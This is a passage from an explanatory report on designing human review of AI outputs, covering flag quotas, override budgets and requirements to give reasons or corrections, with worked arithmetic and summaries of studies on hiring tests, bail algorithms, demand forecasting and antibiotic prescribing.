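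Reviewers find only about one error every two days in the 60 random tables they check daily, but over a five-day week those tables form a sample of 300 that the filter passed over. If the filter works as assumed, reviewers should find two or three errors in that sample. If they find eight, the filter is probably missing far more errors than the organisation planned for.

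## Quotas on verdicts and limits on overrides

A reviewer with plenty of time for each case can still approve all of them. An organisation can prevent this with a quota, which requires reviewers to give a certain number or share of one kind of verdict, such as flagging 5% of cases. It can also set an override budget, which caps how often, or by how much, a reviewer may depart from the AI's recommendation. A minimum number of flags counters too much trust in the AI, while an override budget counters reviewers' overconfidence in their own judgment.

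### The arithmetic of a quota

Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A quota of 100 flags forces at least 70 false alarms, even from a reviewer who recognises every error. A cap of 10 flags forces at least 20 misses. Every flag is either a hit or a false alarm, and every wrong output is either a hit or a miss, so:

flags = hits + false alarms

wrong outputs = hits + misses

false alarms − misses = flags − wrong outputs

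The quota therefore fixes the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of missed errors, but not their total. With 100 flags and 30 errors to find, a perfect reviewer raises 70 false alarms and misses nothing, while a reviewer who catches only 10 errors raises 90 false alarms and misses 20.

It might seem best to set the quota at the expected number of errors, but that number varies from batch to batch. If the AI gets 6% of its outputs wrong, a batch of 50 contains three errors on average. The chance that it contains exactly three is:

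[50! / (3! × 47!)] × 0.06³ × 0.94⁴⁷ ≈ 23%

About 42% of batches contain fewer than three errors, so a quota of three forces false alarms. About 35% contain more than three, so a reviewer who must flag exactly three has to let some errors through.

Larger batches reduce this problem. The number of errors in a batch of *n* outputs has a standard deviation of √(n × 0.06 × 0.94). For 50 outputs, that is 1.7, more than half of the expected three errors. For 5,000, it is about 17, less than 6% of the expected 300. The reviewer must still be able to revise earlier verdicts. Otherwise, they may reach the last few cases short of the quota and flag whatever is left.

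The organisation also needs to know roughly how often the AI is wrong. If a new version cuts the error rate from 6% to 2%, a quota of 60 flags per 1,000 outputs forces at least 40 false alarms. Checking random samples of the AI's work could show when the quota needs to change.

Even a quota of the right size helps only if the reviewer can tell which outputs are most suspicious. The table compares a reviewer who ranks cases well with one who ranks them badly. Each judges 1,000 outputs, 60 of them wrong, and flags only 19 without a quota. The figures use the bell curves of signal detection theory, with a d-prime of 3 for the better reviewer and 1 for the worse one.

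| | Flags | Errors caught, out of 60 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, no quota | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Ranks well, quota of 60 | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Ranks badly, no quota | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| Ranks badly, quota of 60 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The quota makes the first reviewer catch 28 more errors and raise 13 more false alarms, while the second catches only eight more errors and raises 33 more false alarms. In the emissions task, a quota should help a reviewer who notices the wrong year above the column and assumes there was a good reason for using it, but it would do little for one who never looks at the year.

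A quota could also correct the bias of a reviewer who is more willing to overturn the AI's rejections of Germans than of Italians. The organisation could require the reviewer to overturn the same share of rejections for both groups. This works if the AI wrongly rejects both groups equally often. If it wrongly rejects Italians more often, equal quotas would leave more of those errors uncorrected.

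### Forced grades in the workplace

Some employers use a similar rule for performance appraisals, called forced distribution, which prevents supervisors from giving everyone a high grade. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, had supervisors rate workers whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more when supervisors had to vary their grades. The benefit was less clear among people who had already worked under free grading, and the system did harm when workers could sabotage each other.

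This was the only study Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of that compared a forced distribution with ratings that supervisors chose freely. It measured how much the workers produced, not how accurately they were graded. Workers may try harder when good grades are scarce, but an AI system doesn't work harder because a reviewer has to flag 5% of its outputs. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a minimum flag rate would make AI review more accurate.

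Reviewers can also meet a quota by flagging trivial faults, and they might stop looking once they have enough flags. With an average error rate of 6%, even a perfect reviewer would find exactly three errors in fewer than a quarter of batches of 50, so someone who reports three in batch after batch is probably filling the quota. A second person could check a sample of the flags to see how many point to real errors.

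### Managers who overruled a hiring test

The case for limiting overrides is that people often make good recommendations worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could choose whomever they wanted.

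Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain in a job where the median worker left after 99 days and firms paid for weeks of training. But the 445 managers often overruled the test. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one from the same pool was not hired, then divided each pool's total by the largest number possible.

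Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens, which counts as two exceptions. The maximum is 20, which would happen if the manager hired four yellows ahead of all five greens, so the exception rate is 10%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

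A manager might also make many exceptions because the green applicants in a particular month are unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. At the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions didn't bring in more productive workers either.

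The data didn't show who had turned down a job, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant declined. The results held when the researchers looked only at pools with enough greens to fill all the jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. But no firm in the study capped exceptions, and a cap might discourage managers or block justified exceptions. The researchers caution that a manager's judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

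### Judges who overruled risk scores

American judges often decide whether to release a defendant before trial with the help of an algorithm that predicts misconduct (a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

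The researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge did. Comparing misconduct rates alone would be misleading, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct. The researchers also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could use the results of judges who had released nearly everyone with similar risk scores.

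The judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% of them made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way as the others. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

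A cap on every judge's overrides would prevent many harmful ones but would also restrict the judges whose overrides were useful. A court could allow the better judges more overrides, but it would first have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, and most of their estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to do this. Seniority would be a poor guide because the better judges had similar years of experience to the others, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers suggest that teaching judges which outside factors matter might improve their decisions, but they didn't test this.

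Fewer overrides don't necessarily mean better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before standing for re-election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Fear of blame may already make judges reluctant to depart from an algorithm, and a formal cap on overrides would add to any such pressure. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that a recommendation for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because it made judges less liable for mistakes.

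### Limiting the average instead of the number

A cap on the number of overrides treats a small departure from the AI's ranking the same as a large one. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) analyses a more flexible rule mathematically. The firm sets a minimum average test score for the people hired, and the manager may choose any group that meets it. If the minimum is 70 and there are four jobs, a manager who wants someone with a score of 55 has to find three others who average at least 75.

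Setting an average test score for the group hired lets the manager decide which exceptions are worth making. In the model, the manager knows things about applicants that the test doesn't measure but also has personal favourites. The firm should demand a higher average if the manager is more biased or less well informed. When scores, private information and favouritism all follow bell curves, a fixed average is the best rule the firm can set.

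If the firm doesn't know how biased or well informed a manager is, Frankel shows that a minimum average is still the best rule under some further conditions. Managers with little private information and little bias will choose people whose average is above the minimum anyway, so the rule restricts only those who are better informed or more biased. Like any limit of this kind, it applies equally to managers with useful knowledge and managers with strong prejudices.

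### Letting people change the AI's answer a little

A ban on overrides can make people refuse to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Most had to choose in advance whether to use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

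The researchers varied how much people could change the model's predictions if they chose it:

| Permitted changes | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 points on every prediction | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points on every prediction | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 points on every prediction | not tested | 68% |

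People were much more likely to use the model when they could change its predictions by even 2 points. Those with this limited control also made more accurate predictions on average than those with none, because more of them used the model.

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar effect when 157 students in Germany forecast an artificial share price. When students could adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to €5, 69% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% when they couldn't change anything. When they could instead influence how the algorithm weighted one of its inputs, 58% chose it.

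A third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues compared limited changes to a model's predictions with unlimited ones. After a first round of predictions, participants learned how well they had done and chose a method for the second round. The average error was 17.9 points for people who could adjust the model by up to 10 points, 18.2 for those who left the model alone, 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely, and 24.5 for those who relied on their own predictions. Participants had chosen these methods themselves, but the researchers had randomly assigned whether they were offered limited or free changes, and those offered limited changes did better overall. They had also been about as satisfied in the first round as those who could make free changes.

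Participants had no information that the model lacked, so they had little chance of improving on it. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may increase accuracy if forecasters do have such information, which is one reason to ban small adjustments rather than large ones.

A limit on the size of changes also makes little sense when an output is either right or wrong. If the AI reports the previous year's emissions as 41,200 tonnes when the correct figure is 38,900, a reviewer who may change it by only 2% can get no closer than 40,376. A limit on the number of changes would let the reviewer correct the figure completely, and in the first experiment it worked about as well as a limit on size.

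### What a limit on overrides may lose

A reviewer may override an AI because they have information about the case that the AI lacks. The best bail judges are one example. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) cites another, from a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of workers who screened calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. A tight cap on overrides would have made it harder for them to correct such a fault, because many of the errors would have arrived at about the same time.

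Overrides can also reduce discrimination, as on the recruitment platform where recruiters' lists were more balanced by gender than the AI's. Expertise seems to matter too. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals add information that applicants' CVs and other measures don't contain.

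In government, a cap on overrides could undermine the reason for having a reviewer. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He concludes that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. If he is right, a cap may block few useful corrections, but it also makes the promised oversight even weaker. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and once a reviewer has no overrides left, their remaining decisions are arguably of that kind.

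### Deciding when to use an override

A reviewer with a limited number of overrides has to decide whether to use one now or save it. Pokharel and colleagues model this for caseworkers who place homeless households. In each period, two households need the same place. The default rule gives it to the one that is worse off, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other, which might benefit more. The gain from the override is the difference in benefit. A caseworker who cares more about helping the neediest might not call this a gain, but the same mathematics applies to any override whose value the reviewer can judge.

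Let W(t, k) be the expected gain from having *k* overrides left with *t* cases to go, compared with always following the AI. An override gains nothing in a share *p* of cases. In the others, it gains an amount *g* that varies from case to case. The model works backwards from the last case, using this recursion, in which E stands for the average over the possible values of *g*:

W(t, k) = p × W(t−1, k) + (1−p) × E[max(W(t−1, k), g + W(t−1, k−1))]

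The first part covers cases where an override would gain nothing, so the reviewer keeps all *k*. In the second part, the reviewer takes the better of two options. They can save the override and go on with *k*, or take the gain and go on with one fewer. W is zero when there are no cases or no overrides left. It follows that the reviewer should override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override:

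threshold = W(t−1, k) − W(t−1, k−1)

Suppose a reviewer has two cases and one override. Each case has a 50% chance of offering a gain from an override, and that gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. An unused override is worthless after the second case, so the reviewer should then accept any gain. Saving the override for the second case is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, so the reviewer should use it on the first case only if the gain is more than 2.5.

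In the first case, the reviewer has a 37.5% chance of seeing a gain above 2.5. Such gains average 6.25. Otherwise, the reviewer keeps the override, which is worth 2.5:

expected gain = 0.375 × 6.25 + 0.625 × 2.5 ≈ 3.91

A reviewer who spent the override at the first opportunity would expect:

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75

Being selective adds only about 4% here. The threshold rises with the number of cases remaining and falls with the number of overrides remaining. With three cases to go, it would be 3.91 for a reviewer with one override left and 1.09 for a reviewer with two.

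Patience matters much more when a few gains are very large. Suppose nine out of ten gains are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 41. The average gain is still 5, so the threshold is still 2.5, but nine out of ten gains now fall below it and the reviewer should pass them up.

| | Gains spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Mostly gains of 1, rarely 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of using the override on the first case | 37.5% | 5% |
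| Expected gain with the threshold | 3.91 | 4.43 |
| Expected gain from spending at the first chance | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Pokharel and colleagues prove that when a reviewer uses overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on its scale. If every gain were 100 times larger, the threshold would be too, and the reviewer would override just as often. In their simulation with 20 cases and five overrides, a reviewer whose gains included rare, very large ones saved most overrides for the end. A reviewer whose gains were more alike used overrides at a nearly constant rate.

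The model doesn't show that an organisation should limit overrides. It assumes that the reviewer knows each gain exactly and never makes anything worse, so a limit can only do harm. Without one, the reviewer in the two-case example would gain 5 instead of 3.91.

A limit can help if the reviewer overestimates the gains. Suppose the true gain is always 4 less than the reviewer thinks, so some overrides do damage. With unlimited overrides, the reviewer's total gain would average 1. With only one override and the same threshold of 2.5, it would average about 1.16, because the reviewer would skip some of the overrides that looked least valuable. If the overestimate were 3 instead of 4, the limit would slightly reduce the average, from 2 to 1.84.

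Pokharel and colleagues also studied records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers at the time used their own judgment rather than a scoring tool, so the researchers trained a simple model to infer their usual rule and counted departures from it as overrides. When the rule suggested transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to an emergency shelter instead after more people than usual had left transitional housing. Overrides were more common on Mondays and at the start of the financial year.

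These patterns are consistent with caseworkers rationing their overrides, but the evidence is only descriptive. The researchers couldn't observe the benefit of each override. Households that waited over the weekend may have been in worse condition by Monday, which could have led to more overrides without any rationing.

An organisation that limits overrides can check whether the limit is too tight by having reviewers who run out record any further overrides they would have made. A second person could judge a random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. If the reviewer was usually right, the limit is preserving the AI's mistakes. Reviewers also need a way to stop serious errors immediately, such as a dangerous dose of medication, even when they have no overrides left.

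## Requiring reasons or corrections

An organisation can discourage overrides without capping them by making reviewers explain or correct each output they reject. In the emissions task, a reviewer can accept the figure of 41,200 with one click, but a reviewer who rejects it may have to find 38,900 in the table and type it in. This extra work is small, but it gives a reviewer who is tired or unsure a reason to accept. Survey researchers see the same problem when respondents notice that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start to answer "no".

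The designer should therefore require the extra work for accepting an output if reviewers accept too many wrong ones, and for rejecting an output if they keep overruling good ones.

### Typing in the right figure

In their emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required about half of the 2,784 participants to supply the right value whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. The researchers made the AI's figures in the first three of the ten tables either all correct or all wrong, to see whether early impressions would last. They scored only the other seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

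Participants who had to supply the value rejected fewer figures, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. The article's text gives their accuracy as 68%, compared with 66% for the others, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). But its regression, which adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, shows no change in accuracy. The requirement made people more willing to accept the AI's figures, but not clearly better or worse at the task overall.

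The balance would be different in a queue with few errors. Suppose the requirement raises the miss rate by 3 percentage points and lowers the false alarm rate by 4. If four of every seven figures are wrong, the two changes cancel out. If only 30 of 1,000 figures are wrong, the requirement would add about one miss and prevent about 39 false alarms. Accuracy would rise by almost 4 points, although an organisation concerned mainly about misses would still be worse off.

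The same caution applies to the finding that people sceptical of AI were more accurate. They rejected more figures, including more correct ones, but scored higher overall because they missed fewer errors. Readiness to object improves accuracy when more than half of the figures are wrong, but it might not when 3% are.

Neither early impressions nor a bonus made much difference. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong did no better or worse on the rest. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best.

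The results for different kinds of error fit the second explanation. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Neither pay nor pressure can make reviewers apply a rule they don't know, but training might help them catch these errors.

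Beck and colleagues recommend splitting the work if requiring corrections discourages people from rejecting figures. One group would judge whether each figure is right and another would correct the rejected ones, so rejecting a figure would take the judges no more effort than accepting it. The researchers also warn that ten tables may be too few to show the full effect, since typing corrections could become more of a burden over a longer session.

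### Forecasters who had to give a reason

Making it harder to reject a model's output can help when people interfere too much. Companies often start with a statistical forecast of demand, which staff then adjust. Earlier research had found that people change reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignore forecasts that would have been good starting points. Paul Goodwin, who studies business forecasting, tested three remedies in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000).

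Requiring people to record a reason for each change led them to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. Keeping the forecast unless they explicitly asked to change it had the same effects. Asking them to adjust the forecast instead of making a new one was less successful. Since requiring a request without a reason also worked, the benefit may come partly from the extra step rather than from anything people realise as they write.

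The gain in accuracy suggests that the requirement mainly prevented needless changes, because losing many useful ones would have lowered accuracy. Restricting people's adjustments, a stricter approach, did worse. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) found that it prevented some unnecessary adjustments but also deterred useful ones and encouraged excessively large ones.

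These results are compatible with the emissions experiment. In both, the requirement probably moved people towards the machine's answer, which helps if the machine is usually right and does harm if it is often wrong.

An organisation can also require reasons only for the type of change that tends to go wrong. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in Britain. More than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward ones, excluding those at a retailer whose staff were estimating something different. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help. These companies could reasonably have required staff to give a reason for raising a forecast but not for lowering one.

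### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

To reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, Meeker and colleagues required clinicians to justify them. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a condition that doesn't need one, an alert summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to write a reason, which other clinicians would see in the patient's record. Clinicians who cancelled the order didn't have to explain why.

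*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a pilot trial in which clinicians could leave the reason for a prescription blank. If they did, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". The software didn't show the alert for patients whose chronic conditions, such as heart failure, exempted them from the guidelines, so clinicians weren't asked for a reason in cases where the antibiotic was more likely to be appropriate.

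The pilot found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one. The main trial, published in 2016, used the same methods with more statistical power. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than in the control group, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 9 points. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review that covers both trials, notes that participants had already received teaching on the guidelines. The prompt therefore seems to have reduced inappropriate prescribing beyond what the teaching had achieved.

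Most of the benefit disappeared after the researchers switched off the prompt. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing when the trial ended and 12 months later:

| | End of the trial | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Had to justify antibiotics | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Saw how their prescribing compared with their peers' | 4.8% | 6.3% |
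| Control group | about 14% | about 12% |

The gap between the clinicians who had to give reasons and the control group shrank from about 8 points to about 2. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the clinicians who had seen comparisons with the best performers still did significantly better than the control group. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) suggests that the comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, whereas the justifications relied on prompts. An organisation that requires reasons from its human reviewers of AI should probably plan to keep the requirement, because the reviewers may not form a lasting habit.

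### Questions that everyone must answer

Reviewers can also be required to take a step, such as answering before they see the AI's output, that comes before their final verdict and is the same whatever they decide. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested other steps of this kind with 214 people who reviewed AI-assisted writing. Each participant did five tasks, such as summarising a news article, and saw the AI's plan for the task and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

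Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the step that the researchers had assigned to them, then rated it again and wrote feedback. There were four conditions:

- 45 people had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own.
- 50 people had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
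- 59 people had to do both.
- 60 people only had to click "Proceed".

People who named assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but no group's miss rate differed significantly from that of people who just clicked "Proceed". People who named assumptions were also more likely to change their rating of the work than people who just clicked "Proceed", but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for individual differences and repeated tasks.

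The paper's accuracy results are harder to interpret because its two analyses conflict. In the simple comparison, people who named assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. In the adjusted model, they were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for those who clicked "Proceed" and 58% for those who answered the what-if question. People also did worse on tasks with planted errors in the simple comparison, but better in the adjusted model. The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome labels were swapped, so its percentages are rates of wrong answers, though the paper reports them as accuracy. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer naming assumptions to what-if questions, but weak evidence that either is better than no required step.

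Participants rated the two steps together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't significantly reduce misses. They also found it more mentally demanding than naming assumptions. An organisation that chose between these designs by asking reviewers which was most helpful could therefore give them more work without reducing errors.

### Four ways to require a reason

In the emissions task, the software could require a reason when the reviewer rejects a figure, when they accept one, or both. It could also require reasons for a random tenth of the figures, chosen after the verdict so that the reviewer can't predict which ones will need a reason.

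Suppose a reviewer with a d-prime of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.5 judges 1,000 figures, 30 of them wrong. The table is based on the assumptions that having to explain one kind of answer moves the criterion 0.2 away from that answer, and that no design changes d-prime.

| A reason is required for | Reasons written | Errors missed | Correct figures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 | 102 |
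| Every rejection | 87 | 14 | 71 |
| Every acceptance | 837 | 10 | 142 |
| Every verdict | 1,000 | 12 | 102 |
| A random tenth of verdicts | 100 | 12 | 102 |

Explaining rejections takes little time because there are few of them. At a minute each, explaining them would take about an hour and a half, compared with 14 hours for acceptances. An organisation looking for a quick safeguard might therefore require reasons for rejections, which makes automation bias worse. If misses are its main concern, it could require reasons for acceptances only where an error would be most serious, such as for the largest companies.

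Requiring a reason for every verdict is worth the time only if it makes reviewers read more carefully, and the table assumes it doesn't. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of verdicts might achieve some of that improvement with a tenth of the writing, since reviewers could be asked to defend any verdict. Reviewers should be able to change their verdict while they write the reason, or they may defend a mistake.

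Accepting a figure also has to take about as much work as rejecting it. "Looks right" is quicker to write than an explanation of why 41,200 is wrong. The software could instead ask every reviewer to click on the table cell that supports their verdict. A reviewer who accepts 41,200 would then have to click on a cell in the 2022 column, and might notice the year.

### Reasons without any thought behind them

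Reviewers can satisfy any of these requirements without checking anything. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the companies the researchers observed collected this information effectively.

Even a detailed reason may be worthless. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters had ready explanations for random movements in sales. They also retell a story about a news channel that attributed a rise in US government bond prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein, then gave the same explanation when prices fell half an hour later.

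Copied text is the easiest sign to detect. Software can count how often a reviewer pastes the same sentence or submits a reason within a second or two. Identical reasons aren't always empty, though. If an AI keeps reading the wrong column, reviewers may be right to keep writing "wrong year". A better test is to show a colleague one reason and five tables, and ask which table the reason belongs to. If the colleague picks the right one only about a fifth of the time, the reasons contain nothing specific to the case.

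The antibiotic trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, specified that clinicians would get no pre-written justifications to choose from. A menu would be quicker and make the answers easier to count, but reviewers might get used to choosing the first option.

Required corrections can also be meaningless, since a reviewer could reject 41,200 and type in any other number from the table. Beck and colleagues' accuracy measure wouldn't have revealed this, because it recorded whether participants rejected incorrect figures, not whether the values they typed were right. An organisation should score both the rejections and the typed values.

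Another warning sign is a correction rate that falls as reviewers learn how much work a rejection involves. If a reviewer rejects 12% of figures in the first week and 6% in the fourth, the AI may have improved, or the reviewer may have begun accepting errors to avoid filling in the form. If the reviewer still catches as many planted errors as before, the AI's output has probably improved. A drop in that number means the reviewer has become more lenient or less attentive.

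Reviewers may also avoid the work by choosing an answer that doesn't require it. A clinician could enter a different diagnosis that doesn't trigger the antibiotic alert. If reviewers of AI must justify both acceptances and rejections but can mark a case "unsure" with one click, "unsure" becomes the easiest answer, and doubtful cases will accumulate for someone else to resolve.

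## Constraints and training tested against each other

Researchers usually test a course or a constraint against no remedy. Beck and colleagues, for example, made some participants type in corrections but gave nobody a course. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments from 1986 to 2022. Of these, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, and 62 tested choice architecture (changing how the options are arranged or described). Another six combined the two approaches, and none of the 100 compared one approach with the other.

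Comparing the results of separate studies is risky because the studies differ in size, setting, outcome and timing. The training experiments had 232 participants on average, and most took place in laboratories. The choice architecture experiments averaged 2,254 participants, and more than a third took place in the field. The debiasing games reduced biased answers to a questionnaire, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs reduced how often people followed a wrong AI, and there is no way to convert one measure into the other. Researchers also tend to measure a constraint while it is in force, but may measure training weeks after it ended, when some of the effect has worn off.

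Choice architecture is also a poor stand-in for the constraints that organisations use in AI review. Fasolo and colleagues define it as a change made by a designer who already knows which option is better, and that takes no extra effort from the person deciding. Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the AI's figure takes extra effort. The designer of a review process also doesn't know in advance which of the AI's outputs are wrong, which is why a reviewer is needed.

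Constraints and training are also hard to match on time. Each reviewer takes a two-hour course once. If answering first adds 30 seconds to each case, it takes two hours over 240 cases, which is three days' work at 80 cases a day. Over 220 working days it would take about 147 hours, enough for more than 70 such courses. A constraint that beats a single course might not beat a year of regular practice that took the same time.

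### A ban on small changes compared with advice

The closest direct test comes from business forecasting. Goodwin and colleagues had 130 students in Sydney act as forecasters at a company that supplies supermarkets. Each student forecast demand for one product over 41 months, and each month they could accept or change a statistical forecast. The statistical forecast ignored sales promotions, so the students had good reason to raise it in the nine months with promotions. In seven other months the screen showed rumours, such as a sales manager's gut feeling. In the remaining 25 months the students had no good reason to change the forecast.

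The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups:

- The first group could change any forecast by any amount.
- The second group could not make small changes. The software refused any change of up to 31 or 51 units, depending on how erratic demand was. The idea was that people make small changes when they see patterns in random noise, and large ones when they know about a promotion.
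- The third group got advice, but only when a decision broke the researchers' rule. Students who tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion read that this would probably reduce accuracy. Those who left a promotion month alone read that they should consider a change. They could overrule either message with a click.

The table gives each group's average error against the true signal, meaning the simulated demand before the researchers added random noise.

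| | No support | Ban on small changes | Advice | Statistical forecast left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Months with rumours | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Promotion months | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| All 41 months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

The ban made forecasts significantly worse, and the advice made no difference overall. Every group's forecasts were worse than the unadjusted statistical forecast.

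The ban on small changes prevented some needless ones. Students changed about 15% of the forecasts in ordinary months, compared with 21% in the group without support. But when the software refused a small change, students often made a bigger one instead. They did so 35% of the time in ordinary months and 67% in months with rumours, and most of the bigger changes did harm. The average change was 31% of the forecast under the ban and 23% without support. The ban also discouraged useful changes. Students tried to change 65% of the forecasts in promotion months, compared with 76% without support.

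Students who got advice overruled it more than 77% of the time when it was against a change, and followed it 48% of the time when it favoured one. Even so, they rated their system's acceptability to working forecasters at 2.85 out of 5, while the other group rated the ban at 3.35. Asking reviewers which system they would accept could therefore lead an organisation to choose the ban, the more harmful of the two.

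The size of the harm depends on what the error is measured against. Against actual demand, including its noise, the average error was 25.1% with no support, 25.4% with the ban and 22.4% with advice. By that measure, the ban was hardly worse than no support, and the advice looks useful.

The results by type of month suggest a better constraint. Students improved the forecasts in promotion months and damaged them in all the others. Suppose the software had allowed changes only in promotion months, and students had made them as well as the group without support did. The average error against the true signal would have been:

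(25 × 19.6% + 7 × 22.4% + 9 × 22.7%) / 41 ≈ 20.8%

That is lower than any figure in the bottom row of the table. The experiment is therefore evidence against limiting changes by size, but much weaker evidence against constraints in general. Size was only a rough guide to whether a student had a good reason for a change, and students could get round the limit by typing a larger number.

The experiment by Goodwin and colleagues also provides little evidence about training, because it compared a constraint with advice, which in AI review would be called a nudge. The messages gave a one-line reason and appeared after a student had made a decision. Nobody taught the students beforehand why random noise looks like a pattern, or gave them scored practice. Students in all three groups made fewer needless changes in ordinary months as the experiment went on, so there was no sign that the advice had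 taught them anything extra.

### Measures added on top of training

In 2026 Qazi and colleagues published their second trial, with 72 doctors who had all been trained in AI. Adding cues about accuracy to the interface where the doctors read the AI's advice raised their scores by 7.6 points. In the first trial, flawed advice had lowered trained doctors' scores by about 14 points. The two figures can't be used to estimate how much of that loss the cues would recover, because they come from different trials and different comparisons.

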